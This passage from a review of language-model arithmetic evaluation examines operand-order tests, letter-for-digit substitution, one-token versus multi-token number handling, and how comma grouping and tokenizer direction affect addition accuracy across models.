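| Llama-3-8B | 33.0% | 11,918 | 1,678 | 1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.2% | – | 5,402 | 432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 13,324 | 3,232 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.6% | – | 4,546 | 253 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | – | 5,086 | 1,771 |
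| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,442 | 3,961 | 151 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.1% | – | 812 | 25 |

The abstract gives a violation rate of "up to 20%", but Llama-3.1-8B's 13,324 violations are 27 percent of the pairs. The 20 percent figure seems to be a rounded average of the three small models' rates, which is 22 percent.

Greedy decoding should give the same answer all ten times, so both criteria should produce the same count, but for Llama-3-8B the counts were 11,918 and 4,783. The answers evidently varied, perhaps because processing prompts in batches slightly alters the calculations.

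At temperature 0.7, the looser criterion can't separate an order effect from chance. If a model has an even chance of being right on a pair in either order, the looser criterion would flag that pair between 16 and 47 percent of the time, depending on whether it compares the answers one by one or by majority. The stricter criterion requires the model to be right ten times in one order and wrong ten times in the other, which would happen by chance about twice in a million for such a pair. If Llama-3.3-70B's 1,771 violations meet the stricter criterion, they are real and stable effects of order, on 3.5 percent of the pairs. The paper's text supports this reading, but the caption of its table refers only to ten successes, which might also include pairs that the model got right nine times out of ten in the other order.

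Yan and colleagues note that the larger Llama models sometimes violated commutativity more often than the smaller ones, and they therefore doubt that size brings understanding. A simpler explanation is that the models differ in accuracy. A pair answered wrong in both orders doesn't count as a violation, and Llama-3-8B got two-thirds of all problems wrong. Violations can be most frequent when accuracy is near 50 percent, so a fair comparison between models would measure each model's violations against its own prediction noise.

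The violations of commutativity show that these models were not carrying out an exact procedure without mistakes, because a model doing that would give the same answer in both orders. They don't show that the models lack the rule for addition, because a person who knows how to add but sometimes makes mistakes would also get some pairs right in only one order. Passing the test doesn't show much either, since a program that answers 7 to every question would pass.

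### Letters in place of digits

In their second test, Yan and colleagues replace the ten digits with letters. In one version, u stands for 0, d for 1 and a for 2, so 1 + 1 = 2 becomes d + d = a. The rule of addition is unchanged, and they reason that a model that has learned it should do about as well as before.

Accuracy fell from 99.8 to 7.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 93.4 to 9.6 percent for GPT-4o and from 98.9 to 16.1 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The abstract says that accuracy fell to 7.5 percent or less, but several models scored higher than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, still got 56 percent right.

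Besides replacing digits with letters, the letter prompt added a table of sums, a written procedure and two worked examples, while the digit prompt contained only the question and a required format. In the same study, written rules and examples lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with ordinary digits by about 29 points, so the longer prompt may account for part of the drop with letters. Tokenizers may also merge a string such as "dcce" into irregular pieces, which makes its individual symbols harder to work with. Finally, the table lists each sum in only one order (d + u but not u + d), so using it already requires commutativity.

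The results by length for Qwen2.5-7B suggest another interpretation of the collapse. Suppose a model follows the column procedure but gets one column in four wrong on average. Its chance of getting all n columns right is then 0.75 to the power n. The last column of the table shows this chance, using the middle of each range of lengths as n.

| Length of the operands | Measured accuracy with letters | Expected if 75% of columns are right |
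| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| 4–6 | 24.3% | 23.7% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The fit is close, so the very low overall score could come from a model that applies the rule unreliably. The fit is only suggestive, though, because in another table in the same appendix this model scores 29 percent on the shortest problems and almost zero on longer ones.

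A variant of the test supports Yan and colleagues' view that the models depend on familiar patterns of digits. When digits stood for other digits, Qwen2.5-7B got only 1.3 percent of the shortest problems right and none of the longer ones. Familiar sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 probably interfered with the new meanings. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) embeds additions in contexts with increasing amounts of distracting meaning. Unlike a single switch from digits to letters, this graded design can show where performance breaks down.

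The third test compares accuracy across lengths. Yan and colleagues expect the accuracy of a model that uses one consistent procedure to stay level or fall as numbers get longer. Many models instead got worse at four to six digits, improved at eight to ten, and then declined again. Bie and colleagues also found that accuracy doesn't always fall steadily with length. They report that misalignment errors often recur at regular intervals of length, which multi-digit tokens may explain. A rebound could come from how a tokenizer splits numbers, so it doesn't by itself show that a model has memorized patterns for particular lengths.

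### Asking each pair in both orders

A tester who only wants to keep operand order from biasing an overall score could randomize the order of each problem. Over a long test, the two orders would get nearly equal weight. But the model would get each pair in only one order, so the tester couldn't check whether swapping the operands changes its answer. Comparing accuracy between the orders would also mean comparing two different sets of problems, one of which may happen to be harder.

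Asking every pair in both orders removes that difference and can make the estimate of the gap much more precise. Suppose a model is right 82 percent of the time with the longer number first and 78 percent with the shorter first. If the tester asks 200 different problems, each with its numbers in a random order, the gap of 4 points has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 5.6 points. If the tester instead asks 100 pairs in both orders, which is also 200 questions, and the model is right only in the first order on five pairs and only in the second on one, the standard error is about 2.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same approach for comparing two models, by taking the difference between their results on each question. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, such pairing can let testers detect differences several times smaller. The two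 orders should go into separate conversations, because otherwise the model could copy its first answer.

Most of Yan and colleagues' problems have operands of equal length. Swapping 5,432 + 1,234, for example, puts the smaller number first but leaves a four-digit number on each side. Their test could therefore hardly have detected the pattern in Gemma-2-2B, however many pairs it included. Detecting it requires operands of unequal length, with separate scores for problems that put the longer number first and problems that put it second.

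Solved examples can also favor one order. Yan and colleagues print a few-shot prompt whose examples, 1996 + 126 and 1994 + 222, both put the longer number first. If a tester followed them with questions whose operands differ in length, only one order would match the examples. Sun and colleagues avoided this mismatch by matching the examples to each question, but the examples then changed along with the question and may explain part of the gap they found. A tester can separate the effects of example order and question order by using the same numbers throughout and running all four combinations of the two.

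## Numbers that are one token and numbers that are several

How a model reads and writes a number depends on its tokenizer. Llama 3 reads 347 as one token, while Qwen 2 reads it as three. Many researchers avoid this difference by using only numbers that are a single token. This simplifies experiments but removes some kinds of problem from the test.

### Why researchers want one token per number

A one-token number occupies a single position in the text, so a researcher who wants to see how a network represents 347 knows which position to examine. When the answer is one token, the model produces all of it in one forward pass, and the researcher can read the probability of every possible answer at one position.

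Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested only Llama models for this reason. They asked whether the same neurons do the arithmetic when a problem appears as an equation, a word problem or Python code. The three versions differ greatly in length, but each ends just before a one-token answer, so they could compare the same position in all three.

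If an answer takes several tokens, its probability is a product. For a model that writes 578 digit by digit,

P(578) = P(5) × P(7 after 5) × P(8 after 57)

Greedy decoding takes the most probable digit at each step without comparing the probabilities of complete numbers, so it can miss the most probable number. Suppose two models both assign probabilities of 36 percent to 600, 34 percent to 599 and 30 percent to 598 as the answer to a sum. The one with whole-number tokens answers 600. The one that writes digit by digit starts with 5, which has a 64 percent probability of being the first digit, and ends up at 599. If the correct answer is 600 or 599, exact match counts one model as right and the other as wrong, although their probabilities are identical.

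### Three ways to choose the numbers

One solution is to give each model numbers from its own single-token range, as Jobanputra and colleagues did in their subtraction study. This works well for comparing two operations within a model, but it gives different models different problems, with single digits for Qwen3 and numbers up to 999 for Llama-3.

A second solution is to use only numbers that are one token in all the models. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, a study of the geometric patterns that numbers form inside three base models. They found that every whole number up to 520 is a single token for GPT-J, up to 530 for Pythia and up to 999 for Llama 3.1. They checked these limits for numbers standing alone and for numbers after a plus, multiplication or equals sign.

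That check is worth copying, because some tokenizers add a token for a space before the number. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) gives the counts for five model families:

| Number | Llama-3 | Gemma, Qwen | Mistral, Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1 token | 1 token | 2 tokens |
| 10 | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens |
| 100 | 1 token | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |

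A common range of one-token numbers is only as wide as the narrowest range among the models. If Kumar and colleagues had added Qwen or Gemma, their common range would have shrunk to the ten digits. If the answers also had to be one token, only 55 of the 100 possible additions and 42 of the 100 multiplications would remain, and none of the additions would have a carry.

The third solution is to give every model the same problems and let each write as many tokens as it needs. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a task, does this for addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits. Llama and GPT-2 write each answer as one token. Qwen and Gemma write it digit by digit, so the researchers had them generate exactly as many tokens as the correct answer has digits, then checked for an exact match.

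This makes it possible to include digit-by-digit models, but it supplies the length of the answer. If a model was about to write 910 for 27 + 64, the test would stop it after 91 and count the answer as correct. The rule could also be too strict for a tokenizer that adds a token for a leading space, because it would cut off the last digit. Letting the model continue until it writes something other than a digit would avoid the first problem, and ignoring leading spaces would avoid the second.

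### What one-token answers rule out

Kumar and colleagues used operands from 0 to 99, which gives 10,000 ordered pairs for each operation. No sum exceeds 198, so the one-token rule removed no additions. It removed nearly 70 percent of the multiplications, leaving 3,023. Any product above 999 takes at least two Llama tokens, which rules out 6,610 pairs. The other 367 removed pairs have products between 521 and 999 that are not single tokens in GPT-J or Pythia.

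The paper doesn't list the surviving pairs, but the token limits are enough to work out roughly what they are like:

| | All 10,000 multiplications | The 3,023 with one-token answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both numbers have two digits | 81% | 37–45% |
| At least one number is 0 or 1 | 4% | 13% |
| Largest possible product | 9,801 | 999 |

The filter kept at least 88 percent of the multiplications with a single-digit operand but at most 17 percent of those in which both operands had two digits. Multiplication by 0 or 1, which takes no real calculation, became three times as common.

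The scores reflect this selection. GPT-J got 84.2 percent of the additions and 91.0 percent of the multiplications right, Pythia got 77.2 and 91.2 percent, and Llama got 99.6 and 96.8 percent. Kumar and colleagues report these figures to show how many problems remain for their analysis, which uses only correctly answered ones. They do not claim that GPT-J and Pythia multiply better than they add, as the figures would suggest if taken at face value.

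The filter also removed most examples of the largest carry. In multiplication, the units column carries an 8 only when both numbers end in 9, because 9 × 9 = 81. Of the 10,000 pairs, 100 meet this condition, but at most 27 of those have a product below 1,000. Llama got 14 of the remaining pairs right, Pythia 11 and GPT-J 8. Kumar and colleagues required at least 30 correct examples of each value, so they excluded this carry from their analysis.

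The problem with division is that it yields few different answers. Naganna and colleagues wanted 200 correctly answered problems for each operation and format, with as many different answers as possible. For division, they found only about 96 different answers among the equations and about 164 in each of the other two formats, and they advise caution about the results. They counted only the whole part of each quotient, which makes small answers very common. If a tester draws both numbers at random from the same range, the answer is 0 about half the time and 1 about a quarter.

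A minus sign usually takes its own token, so Mueller and colleagues used only subtractions with positive results, to keep answers to one token where possible. This excluded the negative answers that most of the base models in the subtraction study got wrong. They applied the rule to Qwen and Gemma too, even though most of those models' answers took several tokens anyway. The final benchmark has 41,320 additions but only 21,884 subtractions.

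Three of the four models still scored lower on subtraction. Llama-3.1-8B got 96 percent of the additions and 88 percent of the subtractions right, Gemma-2-2B got 65 and 43 percent, and Qwen-2.5-0.5B got 37 and 29 percent. The fourth, GPT-2 Small, got almost everything wrong. Negative answers therefore can't fully explain the lower subtraction scores, at least for these models. The figures are much weaker evidence about which tokenizer is better, because the models also differ in size by a factor of up to sixteen.

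### Four ways to train the same small network

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel and colleagues argue that tokenizers matter more for what a model learns to write than for how it reads numbers. If so, a well-chosen range may not be enough to make a comparison fair. Training adjusts a network according to its loss, which is higher when the network gave the correct next token less probability. On this view, a model that writes 578 as one token learns a different task from one that writes 5, 7 and 8, because it chooses once among a thousand numbers instead of three times among ten digits.

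Ordinary models can't be used to test this claim, because they read and write with the same tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch, with about 3.4 million parameters each, and varied the two sides separately. This gives four conditions:

- 3 4 7 + 2 3 1 = 5 7 8
- 3 4 7 + 2 3 1 = 578
- 347 + 231 = 5 7 8
- 347 + 231 = 578

The main experiment also reversed the digits of each number, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. A network that writes digits then starts with the units and never needs a carry from a column it hasn't reached. The loss counted only the answer's tokens. Here too, each answer had to be one token, so no sum could exceed 999. This excludes about half of all pairs of numbers up to 999, those with a carry out of the hundreds column.

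The researchers trained each condition with ten random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, and eighteen combinations of training settings. This made 720 runs of up to 200,000 steps each. They tested the networks on 500 problems kept out of the training data.

The paper's main comparison used the same training settings for all four conditions. Networks that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, whether they read digits or whole numbers, while those that wrote whole numbers learned less reliably and were less accurate. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that performance depends on output tokenization and is "largely invariant to input tokenization".

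The accuracy of the best networks doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. For closer study, the researchers selected the most accurate checkpoints (saved copies of a network) from each condition, five per condition for the reversed digits and four for a repeat of the experiment in ordinary digit order. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Network reads | Network writes | Digits reversed | Ordinary digit order |
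| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

With reversed digits, the input matters about as much as the output. Reading digits instead of whole numbers raises accuracy by 7.5 points on average, and writing digits raises it by 7.2. The last two rows differ by 13.6 points in that column, but they should be about the same if only the output mattered. The results in ordinary order fit the paper's claim better, since writing digits again adds 7.2 points on average, while reading them adds only 2.9. Even so, networks that wrote whole numbers did almost 6 points better if they read digits.

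These averages are hard to compare fairly because the selected checkpoints come from different training settings. With reversed digits, all five networks that read digits and wrote whole numbers had a learning rate of 0.001. This is ten times the rate in the paper's main comparison, which may not have suited this condition. The averages also hide how often the other runs failed, because they include only the best few of 180. Together, the two comparisons suggest that writing digits made training much more reliable, and that reading digits improved the best results of networks that wrote whole numbers.

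The comparison between the all-digit and all-whole-number networks is more reliable. With reversed digits, three of the selected checkpoints in each group have the same training settings, random seed and number of steps. The all-digit networks scored 100 percent in all three cases, while the whole-number networks scored 89.4, 89.4 and 87.8 percent.

### What the networks compute before they write

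Baeumel and colleagues also tested what each network had computed by the equals sign. They proposed a "minimal computation hypothesis", that a network computes what its next token requires and has no direct incentive to compute more. If so, a network that writes a three-digit answer as one token would need all three digits at that point, while one that writes it digit by digit would need only the first.

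They trained linear probes to predict each digit of the answer from the network's activations, where guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. In networks that wrote the answer one digit at a time, with the digits reversed, the probes recovered only the units digit, which was the next digit to be written. They recovered all three digits by the last layer in networks that wrote the whole number at once. The form of the input made little difference.

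When digits are in ordinary order, a network has to write the hundreds digit first, and a carry from the tens can change that digit. Probes could partly predict the later digits in this order, even though the loss at that point depended only on the first. Probe accuracy on the second digit rose from 11 percent with reversed digits to 29 percent in ordinary order for networks that read and wrote digits, and from 12 to 69 percent for networks that read whole numbers and wrote digits. The researchers explain that a network needs some information about later columns to get the current digit right.

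The gap between 29 and 69 percent is another sign that the input matters, because both kinds of network wrote their answers in the same way. The networks reading digits may still have stored the same information about the later columns as the others, but in a form that a linear probe can't read. Baeumel and colleagues warn that a failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, also found evidence that the number of tokens in an answer affects what a model learns. They trained models on addition with one token for each number from 0 to 999. In a sum such as 123700 + 111600 = 235300, the last token of the answer is the remainder when 700 + 600 is divided by 1,000. To add numbers that span several tokens, the models had to learn arithmetic with remainders, and they came to represent numbers in a circular form, like hours on a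 clock. When the answer fitted in one token, other strategies also worked, and the form the models learned depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights.

Baeumel and colleagues say they can't predict how large the effect would be in commercial models. Their evidence comes from three-digit addition in very small networks, and the evidence from large models is indirect. In *Modular Arithmetic*, for example, they found separate pathways for each digit position in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in models with single-digit tokens. Those models differ in both their input and their output, so the finding can't show which difference is responsible.

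Later training may also weaken the effect. Reinforcement learning can reward a complete solution instead of each token, and a model that writes out its working doesn't have to compute the whole answer in one pass. Baeumel and colleagues tested neither, so their results apply most directly to base models that answer without working. For a current reasoning model, the difference between 578 as one token and 5, 7, 8 as three may matter much less, but no one has measured this by varying the input and the output separately.

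*A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) gives an example from a larger model in which the input clearly matters. The researchers built an exact calculating circuit into Granite 4.2 3B, which was trained on number tokens of one to three digits, but the circuit wrote its results as single digits. In 18 of 19 cases where the modified model failed a problem it had solved before the change, the circuit had calculated the right value, but the rest of the model mishandled it. In five of the 19, the model inserted decimal points, such as by turning the tokens 6 and 4 into 6.4. As a control, the unmodified model was given identical text with only the last number split differently, and it made similar errors. This is evidence that unfamiliar tokens cause errors, but it doesn't show that single digits are a bad choice for a model trained on them.

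### How often papers report the tokenizer

Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers from four major language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL). They searched for titles containing "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic", then kept the papers in which language models had to solve numerical problems. They checked each paper for any mention of how the models split numbers, and inspected the published tokenizers to see which models used multi-digit tokens.

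| How the paper treats number tokens | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| States how the models split numbers | 11 |
| Compares single-digit and multi-digit models without saying so | 83 |
| Tests only one kind of model, without giving this as a reason | 20 |
| Can't be classified, because a tokenizer is not public | 6 |

Even among the 11 papers that mention the tokenizer, only three compare models of both kinds and discuss how the difference affects the comparison. Four use only one kind and explain why, two train their own models, and two mention the tokenizer only as background.

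The survey shows that papers rarely report the tokenizer, but it doesn't show how often the tokenizer changes their conclusions. Many of the 120 papers study word problems or longer reasoning, where the arithmetic may be easy for every model tested. Searching by title also misses papers that test arithmetic but don't mention it in their titles.

Models in the same family can tokenize numbers differently. By the survey's classification, Llama 2 and Phi-3 use single-digit tokens, while Llama 3 and Phi-4 use multi-digit ones. A paper that measures progress between versions of one family may therefore also be comparing two tokenizers. Baeumel and colleagues recommend reporting the number tokenizer alongside basic facts such as parameter count and, where possible, comparing models separately by tokenizer type.

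### Do other tokenizers improve calculation?

If writing digits makes training easier, giving every digit its own token would be a simple way to improve arithmetic. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites controlled experiments by Yang and colleagues in which single-digit tokens consistently outperformed the alternatives.

Giving each digit its own token is not always enough for a model to learn multiplication. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained small Llama-style models to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. Accuracy was 1 percent when the digits stood next to each other and 89 percent when a space token separated them. The space adds no information about the numbers, but it gives the model an extra forward pass before each digit. They found that the activations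 at the space encode the carry into the next digit. The number of steps available for a calculation can therefore matter as much as the number of tokens the model chooses from at each step.

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, took the opposite approach and represented every number, however long, as one token. They wanted a method that uses fewer tokens than long written calculations. In their tests of eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, addition was easy, but harder operations such as multiplication and division could take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of reasoning for a single calculation.

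These systems calculate a token's representation from the number itself, whereas Llama has a separate vocabulary entry for each number up to 999, such as 578. An earlier method, xVal, multiplies a learned pattern by the number's value. To keep the values manageable, it must scale all numbers into the range from −5 to 5, which leaves too little precision for exact arithmetic.

Another method, FoNE, represents a number by its position on several circles, like a set of dials turning at different speeds. This makes addition simple, because adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles on each dial. If F(x) is the representation of x, then

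F(x + y) = F(x) ⊙ F(y)

where ⊙ means multiplying the matching components, treated as complex numbers. The dials wrap around by themselves, so the model needs no separate procedure for carries. Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no comparably simple rule. To find the position of a single dial for x × y, a model needs information from several dials of each operand, and the whole calculation is equivalent to long multiplication.

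Their own method, BitTokens, uses the binary format in which computers normally store decimal numbers. It records a sign, an exponent and a significand, so −6 becomes −1.5 × 2². Small models trained with this encoding learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. The sign is part of the number's token, so a negative answer takes no more tokens than a positive one, and there would be no reason to exclude it from a test.

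These encodings also limit the argument about 578. With FoNE, the model outputs one token, but a program then reads the answer from it digit by digit, so a one-token answer doesn't have to be a single choice among a thousand unrelated options. Baeumel and colleagues' results for whole-number tokens apply to ordinary vocabularies and don't show that every one-token representation is hard to learn.

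Success in small models trained for arithmetic hasn't yet carried over to general language models. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* compared ordinary byte pair encoding with three alternatives: transferring a model to a tokenizer that splits digits in a controlled way, using special number encodings, and working with bytes instead of tokens. None offered a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than byte pair encoding.

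*Broken Tokens?* reports that grouping digits from the right improved arithmetic on large numbers by over 33 percent, without any retraining. It also found that instruction-tuned models handle unfamiliar splits much better than base models, which tend to treat them as misspellings and continue with nonsense. Changing how numbers are split is therefore likely to affect the two kinds of model differently.

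## The same numbers with commas, separators or other digits

A tester can change how a model splits a number without changing its tokenizer, by writing 8302080 as 8,302,080, for example. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added long numbers much more accurately with commas than without. Singh and Strouse published this result in February 2024, along with several controls for other effects of the commas.

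### Commas that move the cuts

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 normally cut long numbers into groups of three digits from the left. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse couldn't choose the tokens themselves and added commas instead. No token in the vocabulary contains both digits and a comma, so each comma forces a cut. The table shows one problem both ways, leaving out the comma tokens.

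| | No commas: groups from the left | Commas: groups from the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First operand | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second operand | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
| Answer | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

With commas, the tokens add up column by column: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. Without commas, the tokens don't line up, because the middle tokens of the operands, 208 and 945, are in tens, while the middle token of the answer, 315, is in hundreds.

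The test had 90 additions, ten for each pairing of operand lengths from seven to nine digits. Numbers of these lengths all take three tokens, not counting commas. Each prompt included eight solved examples with the same operand lengths and punctuation as the question. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6 to 97.8 percent and GPT-4's from 84.4 to 98.9 percent. With one solved example instead of eight, GPT-3.5 scored 68.5 percent without commas and 95.6 percent with them, so the extra examples narrowed the gap only slightly.

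### Familiarity and extra computation

Adding commas changes more than where the tokenizer splits a number. Long numbers in ordinary text often have commas, so that format may have been more familiar from training. Commas are also tokens, so the model ran more forward passes before it finished its answer. Singh and Strouse tested both explanations on GPT-3.5.

To test whether familiarity explained the gain, they replaced the commas with spaces, periods, dollar signs or number signs, as in 8#302#080. The choice of symbol made little difference, so familiarity with the comma itself can't explain the gain. Familiarity with the grouping still might, because groups of three digits counted from the right are familiar whatever symbol separates them.

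To give the model extra computation, the researchers added one or two spaces before and after the plus and equals signs. This lengthened the eight-example prompt from 195 tokens to 213 or 240, close to the 247 tokens of the prompt with commas, but accuracy stayed far lower than with commas. However, these spaces all come before the answer, so they give the model no extra passes between the parts of the answer. Such passes can matter, since Satariyan and colleagues found that a space before each digit helped small networks learn to carry.

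In a further control, Singh and Strouse did provide those extra passes by putting commas where the tokenizer normally splits the number, as in 830,208,0, which takes exactly as many tokens as 8,302,080. These commas didn't help and often lowered accuracy. But the notation is so unusual that GPT-3.5 sometimes "corrected" a number by adding zeros to its last group, which could have hidden a benefit from the extra passes.

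*Broken Tokens?* reports a cleaner test, because its researchers could choose an open model's tokens directly. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. The model's tokenizer would split 8492079913 into 849 · 207 · 991 · 3, and the researchers compared this with grouping the digits in threes from the right, as 8 · 492 · 079 · 913. Accuracy rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. The characters and the number of tokens in the question were the same, so neither punctuation nor a longer question can explain the gain. The model may still have learned to work with groups counted from the right because its training text contained numbers with commas.

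Singh and Strouse also had GPT-3.5 restate each plain problem with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. It gained less when it used commas only in the answer. This further suggests that the form of the input matters, in addition to the output effects that Baeumel and colleagues emphasize. Their experiment, however, varied the tokens during training rather than in the prompt.

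### When the answer is longer than the operands

The 90 problems balanced the lengths of the operands but not the length of the answer. When the numbers had no commas, GPT-3.5's errors seemed to cluster on problems whose answer was longer than either operand, such as two seven-digit numbers with an eight-digit sum. Singh and Strouse therefore built a larger set with 100 problems for each of 13 combinations of operand and answer lengths.

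In 900 of these 1,300 problems, the answer was as long as the longer operand. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got 93.8 percent of those 900 right. In the other 400, the answer was longer than both operands, and the model got 33 (8.25 percent) right without commas. With commas, it made 25 errors across all 1,300 problems.

Singh and Strouse suspect that misaligned tokens cause the errors. When a nine-digit and a seven-digit number have a nine-digit sum, the sum's tokens line up with those of the longer operand but not the shorter one. Two-thirds of the 900 problems had operands of unequal length like this. Even if all 56 errors fell on those 600 problems, the model would still have got 91 percent of them right. Misalignment with one operand therefore did little harm, but GPT-3.5 failed when the answer lined up with neither.

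In all its wrong answers except two unusable replies, GPT-3.5 got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The fourth digit begins the second token, as in 11831536, which is split into 118 · 315 · 36. The model spread its probability for that token almost as widely as in an even guess among ten options, even when its answer was right. Guessing one digit out of ten would give about 40 correct answers in 400 problems, close to the 33 it got.

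The number of carries showed no clear relation to accuracy. This is fairly weak evidence that carries don't matter, because Singh and Strouse didn't control for them when sampling the problems. For the version without commas, they also left the 400 problems with longer answers out of this analysis, and accuracy on the rest was so high that a trend would have been hard to detect.

Across both versions, 81 errors fell outside the fourth-digit pattern. Of these, 75 were off by one in the last digit of a token, so they look like mistakes in carrying between tokens. A final carry also makes a sum longer than its operands, so a tester who sorts problems by carries alone could mistake an effect of answer length for an effect of carrying.

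Answer length may also explain a large difference between two published scores. Buckley (2024) repeated the comma test with 300 additions per model and found that GPT-3.5 got only 50.3 percent right without commas, compared with 75.6 percent in the original test. Both tests used numbers of seven to nine digits and eight solved examples. But Buckley drew numbers at random between 1,000,000 and 999,999,999, so about nine-tenths of them had nine digits. The table gives estimates of how often each way of drawing numbers produces an answer longer than both operands, and of the resulting scores, based on the accuracies from the larger set.

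| Test | Expected share of longer answers | Expected accuracy | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and Strouse, 90 problems | 23% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| Buckley, 300 problems | 51% | 50.5% | 50.3% |

The estimates assume that GPT-3.5 did as badly on ten-digit answers, which the larger set didn't include, and that Buckley's later version of the model behaved like the first. If both assumptions hold, the two scores reflect the same ability, and the 25-point difference comes from how each tester drew the numbers.

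### How newer models split numbers

The comma effect varied even among versions of GPT-4. Singh and Strouse found that it was much weaker in the June 2023 version than in the March one, then stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo. They suspect that larger models cope better with badly placed cuts, but they could only presume that GPT-4 Turbo was smaller. Buckley's test covers more companies:

| Model | Without commas | With commas |
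| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 2.1 | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99.0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | – |

Buckley didn't test the last two models with commas because they already group digits from the right. Anthropic hasn't published the models' tokenizer, but its interface lets users limit the number of tokens in a reply. When Buckley asked for a copy of "1000", the reply was "1" with a limit of two tokens and "1000" with a limit of three. The tokenizer must therefore split the number as 1 · 000, with an unexplained extra token before it. A tokenizer that grouped digits from the left would have produced "100" first.

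On numbers between 10^17 and 10^20, GPT-4o scored 89.7 percent without commas and 96.3 percent with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100 percent without commas. The direction in which Claude's tokenizer splits digits may have helped it, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Buckley expected all future models to cut from the right, and some newer ones do. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Trinity Large splits 1234567 into 1 · 234 · 567, a choice the report bases on Singh and Strouse's finding. Its developers had to replace their first pattern-matching rule, which took minutes on documents with very long strings of digits. OpenAI kept the older direction for GPT-4o, which groups digits in threes from the left, according to Meister's *TokEval* (2026). The direction can be hard to establish for closed models. Bie and colleagues' token counts suggest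 that Claude Opus 4.1 still uses groups of three, but the count is the same in either direction.

It is less clear how Google's models split numbers. Buckley lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as using groups of three digits from the left, while later studies show Gemini 2.5 Pro using single digits. Either Google changed its tokenizer or the earlier entry is wrong. If the entry is wrong, better-aligned groups can't explain the 8 points that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained from commas.

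Singh and Strouse thought the best experiment would be to train the same kind of model on the same text with different rules for splitting numbers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, came close by training fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, but they used existing tokenizers, which split words differently as well as numbers. Meister trained models with 46 tokenizers, including some that group digits from the right, and tested them on language, code and word problems, but not on long additions. Researchers making such comparisons also have to decide what counts as equal training, because a model with three-digit tokens covers more text in the same number of tokens.

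### Digits from other scripts

Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote numbers in the digits of other scripts in *1,729 vs. १७२९*. The title shows the same number twice, the second time in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The researchers began with 500 additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. They dropped 109 with numbers so large that every model in a preliminary test failed, and 55 that they couldn't fit consistently into the number formats they were comparing. This left 336 expressions, with whole numbers and decimals of one to eight digits.

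Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B each received every expression in 20 other numeral scripts. The operation appeared as an English word, such as "plus", and the model had to answer in the script of the question. Accuracy was on average about 66 to 87 percent lower than with ordinary digits, depending on the model.

The models could usually read the digits. In a separate test, they converted numbers from the 20 scripts into ordinary digits with average accuracies from 77 percent for Llama to 92 percent for Claude. But the test did not check whether they could convert ordinary digits into those scripts. A model might read a number and calculate correctly, then fail to write the result in Devanagari. Accepting answers in ordinary digits would have separated this failure from bad arithmetic.

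In the researchers' Chinese example, 3,826,995 becomes 三百八十二万六千九百九十五, with characters for tens, hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands between the digits. This is closer to writing a number in words than to swapping digits, so the Chinese score reflects how well a model converts a different number system as well as how well it handles unfamiliar symbols.

Writing the operation word, or the whole question, in a language that uses the script helped, but naming the script in the prompt didn't noticeably help. The most effective prompt also mapped each native digit to its ordinary equivalent.

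### Periods, spaces and apostrophes

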